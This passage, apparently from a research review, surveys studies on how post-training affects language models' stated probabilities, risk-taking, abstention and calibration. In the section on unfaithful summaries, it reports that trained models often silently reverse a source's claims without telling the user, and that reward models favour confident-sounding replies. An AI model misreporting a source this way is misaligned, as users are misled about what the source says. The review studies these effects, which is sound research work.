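Sun and colleagues divided each number by 8, the largest regret possible under the costs. They did not assume that the model reports its true belief. A negative residual, for example when the model reports 30% but correctly stays silent, may mean that it bases its decision on a different estimate from the one it reports. Belief loss doesn't count errors that leave the report on the correct side of the threshold, such as a report of 18%, so they also measured the squared difference between the report and the correct probability.

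The researchers used three tasks. In the first, which was synthetic, the model saw 300 past cases with five yes-or-no features and had to judge a new case. In the second, it read a short description of the atmosphere and judged the chance of significant or severe hail around Denver. The third used free-text notes on simulated patients who might have pneumonia or a common cold. Known probability models had generated the cases, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability for each one.

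For each task, the researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B in four ways. Belief-only training rewarded accurate probabilities (1 minus the squared error). Decision-only training rewarded low regret and gave no feedback on probabilities. A third method split the training examples between these two rewards. The fourth rewarded the model for reporting an accurate probability and then, in the same conversation, for making a decision that followed from its report. Every decision prompt stated the penalties, which summed to 10 and gave thresholds from 10% to 90%. The researchers then repeated the training on Llama 3.1 8B.

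The table shows how the two models changed after decision-only training, with probabilities and decisions elicited in separate conversations. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Model and task | Total regret | Belief loss | Squared error of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, synthetic | −0.015 | −0.013 | −0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B, hail | −0.184 | −0.020 | −0.024 |
| Qwen3-8B, clinical | −0.180 | −0.035 | −0.040 |
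| Llama 3.1 8B, synthetic | −0.075 | +0.005 | +0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hail | −0.126 | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, clinical | −0.137 | −0.022 | −0.028 |

Decision training generally improved decisions a lot but barely changed reports, except that neither improved much for Qwen on the synthetic task. The separation was also less clear on the clinical task, where decision training reduced Qwen's belief loss by 0.035, which is 44% of the 0.079 reduction from belief-only training. It reduced Llama's belief loss by 0.022, compared with 0.015 for belief-only training, a difference well within the margin of error. On hail, Qwen got only 16% of the benefit of belief-only training. Decision training therefore affected reports a little, and where it did, it made them more accurate.

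The hail task gives the best clue to what the model learned. When Qwen had to state a probability before deciding, the benefit of decision training shrank from 0.184 to 0.032, apparently because the model then based its decision on that mediocre estimate. When it reported and decided in separate conversations, its decisions improved even though they matched its reports 12 percentage points less often than before training. The decisions must therefore have used some information about hail that wasn't reflected in the reports, even if only how common hail is.

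Sun and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a shortcut from evidence to action that bypasses explicit belief. The shortcut would have to be fairly flexible, because when they added an option to defer on the clinical task, the decision-trained Qwen still had 0.123 less regret than the original, without any training on deferral. Training may instead have improved an internal estimate that the model uses for decisions but not for reports. Someone who infers a model's credences from its choices would then say that training had changed its credence but not its report.

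Improving the model's reports did little to improve its decisions either. Belief-only training cut Qwen's belief loss on hail by 0.125 but its regret by only 0.024. Training that rewarded the model for acting on its own reports cut regret by 0.122 when the report was in the conversation, but by only 0.008 when it wasn't. Dividing the examples between beliefs and decisions worked best, cutting belief loss by 0.136 and regret by 0.159 in separate conversations.

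This result doesn't show that safety training leaves beliefs alone, because Sun and colleagues balanced the penalties, making a missed harm the worse error exactly as often as a false alarm. The pessimistic model that multiplies the odds of harm by nine and always weighs the two errors equally would decide perfectly whenever the penalty for a missed harm was nine times that for a false alarm. But when the penalties were reversed, it would warn at a 10% chance of harm instead of 90% and lose a lot of reward. Harm-avoidance training mainly penalises missed harm, and its prompts rarely state any penalties, so an exaggerated credence could earn as much reward as a lower threshold for warning. The experiment shows that accuracy spreads little from decisions to reports, but it can't show whether a one-sided bias would spread further.

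Developers can also train a model's decisions while deliberately keeping its reports steady. Yamin and colleagues did this with the six small models whose probabilities had changed when they saw the stakes. They fine-tuned each model on its own earlier probability, paired with the action that probability implied. When the models answered without reasoning first, the distortion in their probabilities beyond sampling noise fell from around 0.2 to between 0.02 and 0.12. The distortion was two to three times as large in subjects outside the training data as in subjects inside it, but describing the payoffs in a new way added at most 0.02. In contrast, the ability to choose the right action carried over well to new subjects and less well to new descriptions. We would expect this difference if the models had learned two partly separate skills, keeping their reports steady and applying costs.

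### Training on reactions

Wu, Li and colleagues reported in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (October 2026) that the effects of training spread much further. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Beck, a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes a person's immediate thoughts, rules for living, ways of coping, memories and explanations of events. If training a language model on only the immediate thoughts gave it something like the core belief, the other four should change too.

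The researchers chose six beliefs in three opposing pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote roughly 343 brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. The events and questions were the same for all six, and words naming a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies. They then trained ten open models, ranging from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one belief at a time.

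To measure the effect, clinicians wrote a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. Nine clinical raters who weren't told which belief each reply represented matched 79.5% of the replies to the intended belief, compared with the 16.7% expected from guessing. The researchers counted the reply with the highest average log probability per token as the model's choice, instead of having the model write an answer.

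After training on questions about immediate thoughts, models also chose the trained belief more often on five kinds of question that the training data had not covered: statements about the self, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events. On these questions, they chose it 16.7% of the time before training and between 31% and 41% afterward. The increase was roughly as large as on the questions about immediate thoughts.

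Wu and colleagues tested several simpler explanations:

- **Fine-tuning itself.** They trained three of the models on emotionally neutral replies to the same events. In all 18 combinations of belief and random seed, each model chose a belief more often after training on it than after neutral training.
- **Copied wording.** No reply in the questionnaire appeared word for word in the training data. In Llama 3.1 8B, even the third of questions whose target replies least resembled the training text, relative to the alternatives, shifted by 15 points.
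- **Giveaway sentences.** Training on the half of the sentences that revealed the belief least clearly produced a smaller shift overall, but it spread to other kinds of question in about the same proportion.
- **General gloom or cheer.** Among choices of the right tone, positive or negative, models picked the trained belief 46 to 52% of the time, against 33% if tone were all that mattered. The exception was "unlovable", which raised choices of "worthless" even more.

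These controls rule out crude copying, but another of the researchers' checks makes the belief interpretation less certain. They measured how likely each reply was after the request "Say something" and subtracted this from its score in the questionnaire. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift then fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief over others of the same tone. Training had therefore mostly made the model more likely to produce certain sentences whatever the situation. This doesn't refute the belief interpretation, since a person who felt incapable might also say so unprompted, but the result would look the same if training had only made a family of sentences more probable. Judgments about other people also changed by similar amounts, so "belief about the self" may be too narrow a description.

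Behaviour on unrelated tasks is better evidence. Wu and colleagues added an "I don't know" option to 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On questions that both the "incapable" and the "capable" version of a model had answered correctly without that option, the "incapable" versions gave "I don't know" an average probability of 10 to 20%, and the "capable" versions 3 to 4%. The ratio ranged from 2.7 to 5.6. Because both versions had been trained, part of the difference from the original model's behaviour may come from the "capable" training making abstention rarer, so the ratio doesn't show how much the "incapable" training increased it.

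The "incapable" models hadn't lost any knowledge, since the two versions got almost the same number of questions right when they had to answer. They hadn't simply learned the phrase "I don't know" either. It appeared in four of the 343 "incapable" replies and five of the "worthless" ones, yet the "worthless" training had a smaller effect. But abstaining is an action, so the cause could be lower confidence or a higher threshold for answering.

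Beliefs about oneself are also very different from beliefs about the probability of a blood clot. A few of the other measures are more similar, because they concern what will happen or how sure the model is. The next table shows the difference between the negative and positive versions of each belief, as a range over five sets of trained models.

| Measure | Worthless vs worthy | Unlovable vs lovable | Incapable vs capable |
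|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", percentage points | +0.8 to +7.4 | −0.6 to +6.2 | +6.8 to +15.8 |
| Expecting bad treatment from others, points | +9.7 to +12.3 | +11.6 to +14.7 | +8.1 to +9.4 |
| Share of money expected back in a trust game, points | −4.5 to −3.1 | −5.5 to −1.6 | −2.5 to −1.3 |
| Stated confidence, scale of 1 to 9 | −2.45 to −1.39 | −1.36 to −0.85 | −2.33 to −0.73 |

All three kinds of negative training made models expect worse from other people and state less confidence than the positive versions did, even though none of the training replies involved a forecast. This suggests that a consistently negative voice can lower expectations in general, which may matter more for the question of pessimism than the specific beliefs that interested Wu and colleagues. But it isn't yet evidence of a pessimistic shift as this report defines it, because there were no real outcomes to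 compare the expectations with. The models trained on positive replies might have been further from the truth.

### Why the results differ

The breadth of the training data may help explain why the two studies' results differ. Each of Sun and colleagues' models was trained on one task in one format, while the reactions in the other study covered 173 situations. Training a model only on hail forecasts is unlikely to change much besides how it handles hail forecasts. But in the hail experiment, decision training hardly changed even the model's reported probability of hail, so narrow data can't be the whole explanation.

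Training a model on a narrow set of choices sometimes also changes its answers on other subjects. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) trained models only on choices between two lotteries, answered with the letter A or B. All the probabilities were given, so the models never had to estimate a risk. Each model learned to choose according to a single utility function, and some of these functions favoured taking risks. The researchers then gave versions of Qwen2.5-7B a standard questionnaire about activities such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet or betting a day's income on a horse race. The version with the most risk-seeking training gave these activities the lowest risk ratings and rated itself the most willing to take financial risks. The differences were largest in finance, the subject closest to the lotteries.

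That looks like a change in belief caused by training on choices, but the evidence is weak. A risk rating from 1 to 7 combines the chance of a bad outcome with how bad it would be, so a model that had become less averse to losses could give lower ratings without changing its probability estimates. The comparison also involves only one small model.

In the lotteries and the first-person reactions, unlike in the hail forecasts, all of the training answers express the same attitude. In Sun and colleagues' data, the right action at a given probability depended on the costs in the prompt, so the answers taken together were neither cautious nor reckless and gave the model no attitude to learn. Wu and colleagues have some direct evidence that consistency matters. Replacing part of the training replies with replies from other beliefs made the shift less specific to the target belief, by 6.2 points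 on average, than replacing them with neutral replies. Harmlessness data resemble the consistent case, because they mostly favour caution whatever the subject.

A third explanation is that Sun and colleagues taught a task, while Wu and colleagues taught a character. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches by using each to make models averse to risk with money and other resources, but only to a set degree. Some models learned from worked answers to gambles. Others never saw gambles in the format of the test, and learned to respond as they would with a self-description in the prompt, including lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid".

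When the researchers changed the form of the test, for example by replacing numbers with words like "likely", the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time on average. The models that had practised on gambles chose it 46 to 57% of the time. When they had to divide a budget without a menu of options, these models often staked all of it. On two Gemma models, though, practice on gambles worked as well as character training or better. The comparison also favours character training, because it uses the best of twelve self-descriptions.

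Dhoot and colleagues found that statements of identity worked better than rules on all four models. They suggest that "I am risk-averse" is evidence about what kind of character the model is, whereas a rule like "whenever X, I do Y" covers only one kind of situation. Taking on the character also gave all four models a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which nobody had asked for. They didn't measure whether the character changed the probabilities the models give to events.

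Character seems to be part of the answer, but Wu and colleagues found that models absorbed much of the material even when it wasn't in their own voice. They presented the same reactions in four ways: as the model's own replies, as the thoughts of someone called Sam, as entries in a thought record and as examples on a therapy worksheet. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22.0 points for the model's own replies and 11.2 for the worksheet. Across three models, the least effective presentation kept 51 to 61% of the spread. Safety training is almost entirely in the model's own voice, because it rewards the replies the model writes to users.

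The two main studies also define belief differently. Sun and colleagues use the word for a number the model states, which they can check against a correct one, while Wu and colleagues use it for a pattern in a model's responses across situations. The decision-trained models might qualify as having changed their beliefs about hail under Wu and colleagues' looser definition, since their choices improved and the improvement on clinical notes extended to a new kind of choice. But Wu and colleagues have shown no change in belief about the world under the stricter definition. Accuracy on factual questions hardly differed between the negative and positive versions of Llama and Gemma, and was 1.5 to 5.5 points lower for the negative versions of Qwen3-8B. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore disappears when the same definition is applied to both studies. Neither study found that training on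 behaviour made a model's stated probabilities of events systematically too high.

Consistency of attitude probably explains most of what remains, and the model's own voice probably makes the effect stronger. If so, harm-avoidance training has the features that make spread more likely, and the hail result is a poor guide to its effects. The attitude would be more likely to show up in confidence, abstentions and vague judgments of danger than in a numerical estimate from explicit evidence. Comparing models before and after actual harmlessness training tests this more directly than any of the experiments here.

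Model size may also matter. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B are weak by current standards, and Smolin and Wilder found that a single number predicts both reports and decisions much better in highly capable models. If a highly capable model uses one estimate for both, training that changes its decisions by changing that estimate would also change its reports. But training could instead change only the decision threshold, which should be easier with a capable model than a weak one. Repeating the hail experiment on a frontier model, with unstated costs that always favoured a warning, would show which happens.

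## Evidence of pessimism after harm-avoidance training

Three finance researchers have come closest to testing how harmlessness data affect both a model's choices and its forecasts. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, fine-tuned several language models on examples of good behaviour, then compared how each model gambled and predicted companies' spending before and after. (This is a different Ouyang from the one whose 2022 paper described reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

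Their most detailed results come from Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023. They chose it because it started with few ethical constraints, which left plenty for tuning to change. Mistral 7B is very weak by late-2026 standards, so these results are better evidence that an effect can occur than of its size in current models.

The training data consisted of 58 examples about harmlessness, 59 about helpfulness and 61 about honesty. Each example had a user's request, a good reply and a bad one. When the user asked how to make a bomb, for instance, the good reply was a refusal. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Mistral on each set and a fourth copy on all three, without reinforcement learning. On test questions outside the training data, the harmlessness copy chose the harmless reply every time, compared with 56% of the time before fine-tuning.

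### A lottery with stated odds

In one task, each model had $10 and could stake any part of it on a bet with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake. Over 100 trials, the untuned model staked $5.65 on average, the copy trained for harmlessness $3.62, and the copy trained on all three aims $1.05. With $100, the untuned model staked about $59 and the copy trained on all three aims staked nothing.

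This mainly tests preference, because the prompt states the odds. If a win adds $2.50 for every dollar staked, the average gain per dollar is 0.33 × 2.50 − 0.67 = $0.155, so a model that cared only about its average winnings would stake all $10. It would stop betting only if it thought the chance of winning was below 1/3.5, or 28.6%. A model could in principle distrust the stated 33% by that much, but a stronger dislike of losing money is a simpler explanation. Such a dislike isn't a mistake, either. Someone whose only wealth is the $10, and who values an extra dollar in inverse proportion to her wealth, should stake 62 cents.

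The researchers also had the model choose between six gambles, divide money between a stock index fund and a government bond, and rate its willingness to take risks. The table gives the average answers.

| Tuning | Lottery stake, out of $10 | Gamble chosen, 1 (safest) to 6 | Amount in stocks, 0 to 10 | Willingness to take risks, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 | 6.28 |
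| Harmlessness | 3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 | 6.27 |
| Helpfulness | 4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 | 7.02 |
| Honesty | 3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| All three | 1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 | 4.05 |

Harmlessness training made Mistral somewhat more cautious with money but left its self-rating unchanged. The copies trained for helpfulness and for honesty chose much safer gambles than the untuned model, yet put more money in stocks. If training had made them more risk-averse, we would expect both answers to become more cautious. Only the copy trained for all three goals became much more cautious on every measure. It also had about three times as many training examples as the others, so the amount of training could matter as much as the content of the examples.

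Some of these models may have been giving the same answer almost regardless of the question. The helpfulness, honesty and all-three copies chose the second-safest gamble in all 100 trials. When asked to describe their attitude to risk, all four tuned copies called themselves risk-averse every time out of 100, while the untuned model did so 35 times. The helpfulness copy gave this answer even though it rated its willingness to take risks at 7 out of 10.

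An earlier run of the lottery, with another version of Mistral, makes a default answer look even more likely. The bet was equally likely to double the stake or lose it. The harmlessness copy staked exactly $5, half its money, every time, compared with an average of $6.98 before tuning. This bet gains nothing on average, so an agent with any dislike of risk should stake nothing, and one that enjoys risk should stake everything. A model might stake half if it had learned to give moderate answers.

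Ouyang and colleagues argue that the risk aversion is lasting, because instructions didn't remove it. The all-three copy staked nothing in the $10 lottery even when they told it that it was a risk-loving agent. But it also staked nothing when told it was risk-neutral or risk-averse, so this could be a fixed answer rather than a strong preference. Its self-rating did respond to the instructions, rising to 6.2 when it was told it was risk-loving. The harmlessness copy followed the instructions closely in the lottery, staking $9.00 as a risk-loving agent and $0.10 as a risk-averse one. Harmlessness training alone had therefore changed the model's default behavior without making it unable to take risks.

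The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and small versions of Llama and Qwen. Across the five models, a 10% increase in the share of ethical questions answered correctly went with a 2 to 8% fall in risk-taking. With so few models, one unusual case can strongly affect this estimate, and Mistral had both the largest gain in ethics scores and one of the largest falls in risk-taking. A comparison of many existing models points weakly in the same direction, with rank on a public safety leaderboard explaining only about 9% of the variation in rank on self-rated willingness to take risks.

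### Forecasts of company spending

In the forecasting task, the model had to work out the answer itself. The researchers split transcripts of S&P 500 companies' earnings calls from 2015 to 2019 into passages of under 2,000 words. For each passage, they asked Mistral how the company planned to change its capital spending over the next year. An answer of "increase substantially" scored 1, "increase" 0.5, "decrease" −0.5 and "decrease substantially" −1. "No change" scored 0, as did an answer that the passage gave no information. Each call's score was the average over its passages.

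A dislike of risk doesn't directly explain a lower score here, because the model has no money at stake and the question is only about what the company plans. We can't tell from the scores whether the model interprets the passage differently, which would be a change in belief, or interprets it as before but answers more guardedly, which would be a change in report.

The next table covers 9,348 calls. The last column shows how much later investment rose, on average, when a copy's score rose by one standard deviation, relative to the same figure for the untuned model.

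| Tuning | Mean score | Middle half of scores | Link with later investment (untuned = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.124 | 0.069 to 0.155 | 1 |
| Harmlessness | 0.050 | 0.017 to 0.076 | 2.8 |
| Helpfulness | 0.043 | 0 to 0.074 | 2.8 |
| Honesty | 0.009 | 0 to 0.019 | 1.9 |
| All three | 0.001 | 0 to 0 | 0.6 |

A model would average about 0.124 if it answered "increase" for one passage in four and gave a zero-scoring answer for the rest. By the same calculation, the harmlessness copy's average corresponds to answering "increase" for one passage in ten, and the all-three copy's average to one in 500.

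This fall may not reflect pessimism. More capital spending isn't always good for a company, and a model that had become more pessimistic about business should predict more cuts. But the harmlessness copy's scores for individual calls ranged from −0.125 to 0.27, compared with −0.5 to 1 for the untuned model, so tuning seems to have made extreme answers rarer in both directions. The helpfulness copy also scored slightly lower than the harmlessness copy, and the honesty copy much lower, so the fall doesn't depend on examples about avoiding harm.

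Each copy trained on a single aim had lower scores than the untuned model but predicted later investment better. One explanation is that the untuned model output "increase" for many passages in which managers announced no increase. A copy that output "increase" only when the passage supported it would have a lower average score but track later investment more closely. The correlation between the untuned model's scores and the harmlessness copy's was only 0.015, which is consistent with this explanation. If tuning had lowered every score by the same amount, the correlation would have been 1. If the harmlessness copy did become more selective, its lower scores reflect greater accuracy rather than a shift toward pessimism. The improvement in predicting investment was small in practical terms, because company characteristics and past investment already predicted most of the variation.

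Ouyang and colleagues also conclude that heavily tuned models systematically underestimate companies' investment plans. Their regression can't show this, because it tests whether higher scores go with higher investment. Subtracting 0.1 from every score wouldn't change the result. To find a bias, they would have to compare the average forecast with what companies did, for example by using the intercept of a calibration regression.

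The all-three copy's scores probably reflect a default answer. At least half of them were exactly zero, which can mean either a forecast of no change or a statement that the passage gives no information. A model that had learned to decline questions could therefore score zero on nearly every passage without making a forecast.

The results for GPT-4o support this interpretation. Tuning on all three aims didn't raise its ethics scores, which were already above 90%, and hardly changed how much risk it took. Yet its investment scores fell to near zero on a sample of 500 transcripts, as did those of the other models. A habit picked up from fine-tuning on a small set of short conversations could explain that fall, while better ethics or more caution could not. The scores were near zero whether the models answered as investors or as managers. The researchers took this as a sign that tuning had changed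 how the models process risk, but a default answer would also be the same in both roles.

On a test of recognising sentiment, the accuracy of the all-three copy of Mistral fell from 70% to 17%, which the researchers say may have contributed to greater pessimism. The test measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the errors were too negative. The tuned versions of the other models did about as well as before, except for Qwen, which improved from 39% to 61%.

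Wu and colleagues used neutral replies to separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of a particular belief, and the same control would be useful here. If a copy of the model tuned on 178 neutral conversations also predicted no change for almost every company, the result would have little to do with harmlessness and honesty. Together, the experiments give fair evidence that tuning can make a small model choose more cautiously, but little evidence that it makes the model expect worse outcomes.

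### Summaries that change what a source claims

Training can also make a model misreport someone else's claim when its only task is to pass it on. Suppose a leaflet claims that a sore calf after a flight is never a blood clot, and a user asks a model to summarise it. A faithful summary would repeat the claim, perhaps with a separate note that it is wrong. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* that models often change such claims without telling the user.

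The researchers built 940 pairs of documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair were identical except that one claim agreed with what models believe and the other contradicted it. They asked 22 model versions to summarize each document in one sentence, and another language model judged whether each summary reported the claim faithfully. All 22 versions were faithful more often when the claim agreed with what models believe, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points.

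The researchers measured the gap at successive stages of post-training in some open models. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, it rose from 4.2 points after fine-tuning on example answers to 31.2 points after direct preference optimization. Between the same stages, it rose from 6.3 to 26.1 points in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 5.0 to 11.3 points in OLMo 3 7B. A later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check, didn't remove the gap in any model family.

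Preference training also made the changes harder to notice. On documents about unsafe or socially biased claims, 91% of the larger Tulu model's summaries were faithful after fine-tuning, but only 36% were after preference optimization. The share that stated the opposite of the source without any warning rose from 6% to 47%, while the share that softened the claim rose from 2% to 5%.

To isolate the effect of safety data, Zahraei and colleagues post-trained Llama 3.1 8B with and without it, using the Tulu 3 data and methods. Leaving it out reduced the model's average score on safety tests from 80 to 48, but the gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Without safety data, the model was 7.5 points more faithful on the safety-related documents but slightly less faithful on those about ordinary facts and mathematics, so the overall change was small.

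Safety data therefore make models more likely to alter unsafe claims, but most of the overall gap has another cause. The researchers suspect that preference training penalises a faithful summary of a false or harmful document as if the model were making the document's claims itself. When they rebuilt the preference data so that faithful summaries of such documents were the preferred answers, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This supports their explanation, although about half the gap remained.

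The experiment measured whether summaries were faithful, not how probable the models thought anything was, so it doesn't suggest that their credences changed. On political and historical questions, where the models had no firm belief, the gap was close to zero. The models seem to replace a source's claim with what they already believe. The effect isn't always pessimistic. Reversing a document's claim that a safe vaccine is deadly makes the world sound less dangerous, while reversing a claim that a poison is harmless makes it sound more dangerous.

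The study is nonetheless good evidence that, after training, a model can state something different from what the user asked it to report and give no sign of having done so, as the report hypothesis requires. Asking the model to explain its reasoning didn't reliably help, and in larger models it often widened the gap. The effect was also stronger in more capable models, rising from 7.2 points in Llama 3.1 8B to 26.1 in the 70B version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap when asked directly for a summary. On safety-related documents, though, it refused the task 47% of the time, which a user can see, and silently reversed the claim only 1% of the time.

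Silent reversals may be less common outside the laboratory. The researchers found only two among 4,592 responses to real posts containing health misinformation. When the models misreported a post, they usually softened its claim rather than reversing it. The claims in the posts were less forceful than those in the invented studies, which may explain the difference.

### Omission bias, triage and hazards

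Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing. Suppose a drug would remove a 10% risk of serious harm but has a 2% risk of causing equally serious harm. Someone who weighs both harms equally should recommend it, but someone who considers harm caused by the drug six times as bad should not, because 6 × 2% is 12%, which is more than 10%.

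In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people. The models usually favoured inaction in moral dilemmas. Most also tended to answer "no", so their advice could change when the same choice was worded differently. The researchers compared models with and without fine-tuning, and traced these biases to the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

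That makes their study one of the few to compare models before and after such training, but it measured recommendations rather than probability estimates. A model that recommends against the drug might weigh harm caused by acting more heavily than harm caused by not acting, or it might think that the drug causes harm in 12% of cases. Asking separately for the probability of harm would help distinguish these explanations. Training that rewards refusals could strengthen omission bias, since refusing is a way of not acting. But chatbot training also teaches much besides refusal, so the comparison can't show that safety training in particular caused the bias.

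A tendency to answer "no" can also look like omission bias if every question asks whether to act. Asking both whether to give a drug and whether to withhold it helps separate the two, because a model that simply prefers "no" will contradict itself by answering "no" to both. *OMIT the Action* (2026) is about measuring omission bias independently of how the question is framed.

In medical triage tests described by Ramaswamy and colleagues, OpenAI's health tool advised too much care in most nonurgent cases and too little in about half of the emergencies. The tests recorded only the tool's recommendations. Exaggerating danger could explain the excess care but should make it rarer for the tool to advise too little. Grok 4.1 more often recommended too little care than too much.

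Yamin, Kelly and colleagues asked models for the probability of an emergency and found that capable models ranked patients well. But a model can rank patients well and still be severely pessimistic. If it multiplied the odds of an emergency by nine for every patient, it would give far too many patients a high probability without changing their order. Detecting this pessimism would require checking the calibration of versions of the model with and without safety training.

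In their hail experiment, Sun and colleagues compared a model's estimated probability of hail with a known correct value. But they measured accuracy by squared error, which is the same whether the model overestimates the chance of hail by 10 percentage points or underestimates it by 10. Wang and colleagues' ratings of dangerous activities are even less informative about hazards, because they aren't probabilities.

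### Hedged forecasts and the Metaculus results

Forecasting questions offer a better test, because they require probabilities for real events whose outcomes are eventually known. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues described a forecasting system they built from the language models of the time. The system seldom gave very low probabilities, and they suggested this was because safety training made the models hedge. They didn't compare the same model with and without safety training, so this was a hypothesis.

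Hedging also differs from pessimism because a model that hedges overestimates the chance of an unlikely peace agreement as much as the chance of an equally unlikely war. The two would look the same if the questions covered only rare disasters.

Forecasting systems have improved greatly since then. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small that spring but about 20 points a year before that. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and AI systems. No AI had won it before.

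How much pessimism could a tie like this hide? Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, multiplied by 100. Suppose that an event has a 10% chance, that the professionals report 10% and that a pessimistic system reports a higher number q. The system's average loss relative to the professionals is

100 × [0.1 × ln(0.1/q) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/(1 − q))].

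For q = 30% this is 11.6 points per question, and for q = 12% it is 0.2 points. If the best AI systems knew as much as the professionals but tripled the probability of everything unlikely, they would be far behind. Because they tied, such a large, general distortion is improbable in these systems' forecasts. The 20-point gap in the earlier comparison was easily large enough to allow for one.

A distortion confined to harmful events is much harder to exclude. If one question in ten concerned such an event, raising the probability given on those questions from 10% to 30% would lower the average score by only 1.2 points. Slightly better answers on the other nine could offset that loss. The overall result therefore doesn't show whether the systems overestimated or underestimated the probability of wars, epidemics or disasters.

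There are two more reasons not to read too much into the tie. The teams entered complete forecasting systems, whose designers can combine many answers and correct known biases, so a system can forecast accurately even if its underlying model is biased. Also, nobody is waiting to act on a tournament forecast. A model that raises its estimate only when a user is about to take a risk could do very well on Metaculus and still give the woman with the sore calf an inflated probability.

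None of these studies collected a model's stated probabilities for harmful events before and after harm-avoidance training and compared both sets with what happened. Researchers could run this experiment on existing models. Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 are available at successive stages of post-training, and Zahraei and colleagues have trained two versions of Llama, one with safety data and one without. Researchers could give both versions the same questions about harmful and neutral events from after their training data ended. If the version trained with safety data overestimated the probabilities of harmful events more than the other version did, but did not overestimate those of neutral events more, that would be direct evidence of a pessimistic shift in its reports. Bets on the same events could then help show whether its credences had shifted too.

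## What post-training changes in confidence and internal representations

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 includes a pair of charts comparing the model's calibration before and after post-training. OpenAI gave both versions the same multiple-choice questions and recorded the token probability of each lettered option. The model was well calibrated before post-training, meaning that these probabilities closely matched how often the options were correct, but it was much less so afterwards.

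Some readers concluded that post-training had damaged the model's sense of its own uncertainty, or had taught it to exaggerate to please raters. Others replied that the second chart doesn't measure belief, because a token probability is only the chance that the model will output that token. A text predictor that is 80% sure of A should say "A" about 80% of the time, because it is imitating how often that answer appears. But a model rewarded for good answers should say "A" every time, as anyone taking an exam would. Its token probability for "A" would then be close to 100%, and the chart would make it look badly overconfident even though its credence was still 80%.

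The size of this effect follows from the formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose a question has two options, the original model gives A a calibrated probability of p, and a correct answer earns one point. If the model can't memorise the answers, the expected reward is p for A and 1 − p for B. Training therefore multiplies the odds of A by exp((2p − 1)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.2, the results are as follows.

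| Credence in A | Token probability of A after training |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 80% | 98.8% |
| 90% | 99.8% |

The token probabilities are now far too high, but they are still in the right order, so someone who knew β could recover the credences from them.

This defence shows only that post-training may have left GPT-4's credences unchanged, because a model whose credence in A had really risen from 80% to 98.8% would produce the same chart. The defence also applies only to forced choices. It doesn't explain why trained models are overconfident when they state their confidence in words, since a model that answers "A" every time can still say that it is 80% sure.

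In some older chat models, token probabilities indicated whether an answer was right better than the model's stated confidence did. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, asked four models factual questions and told them to add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's label matched whether its answer was right 53% of the time, while a cut-off on its token probabilities matched 67% of the time. For Llama 2 7B the figures were 45% and 73%, but Llama got only 30% of the questions right, so labelling every answer "uncertain" would have matched 70% of the time. The cut-offs were also chosen using a sample of the same questions, which may have raised their scores. Still, stated confidence and token probabilities correlated only weakly (0.22 to 0.37 on these questions), so the models' labels evidently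 left out some of the information in their token probabilities.

### Why trained models sound so sure

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared two open models before and after preference training, one using reinforcement learning from human feedback and the other using direct preference optimization. Each version answered commonsense questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were widely spread before preference training and mostly high afterward.

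The researchers suspected the reward models. They took pairs of replies in which one was better, added made-up confidence ratings, and recorded which reply scored higher. The table gives the results, excluding ties, for ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and for Tulu 2 DPO, a language model that can also score replies.

| Comparison | Choice counted | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
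| Better and worse reply, no ratings | worse reply | 8% | 25% |
| Better reply rated 0 to 3, worse reply rated 7 to 10 | worse reply | 59% | 36% |
| Same better reply, high or low rating | high rating | 97% | 60% |
| Same worse reply, high or low rating | high rating | 87% | 59% |

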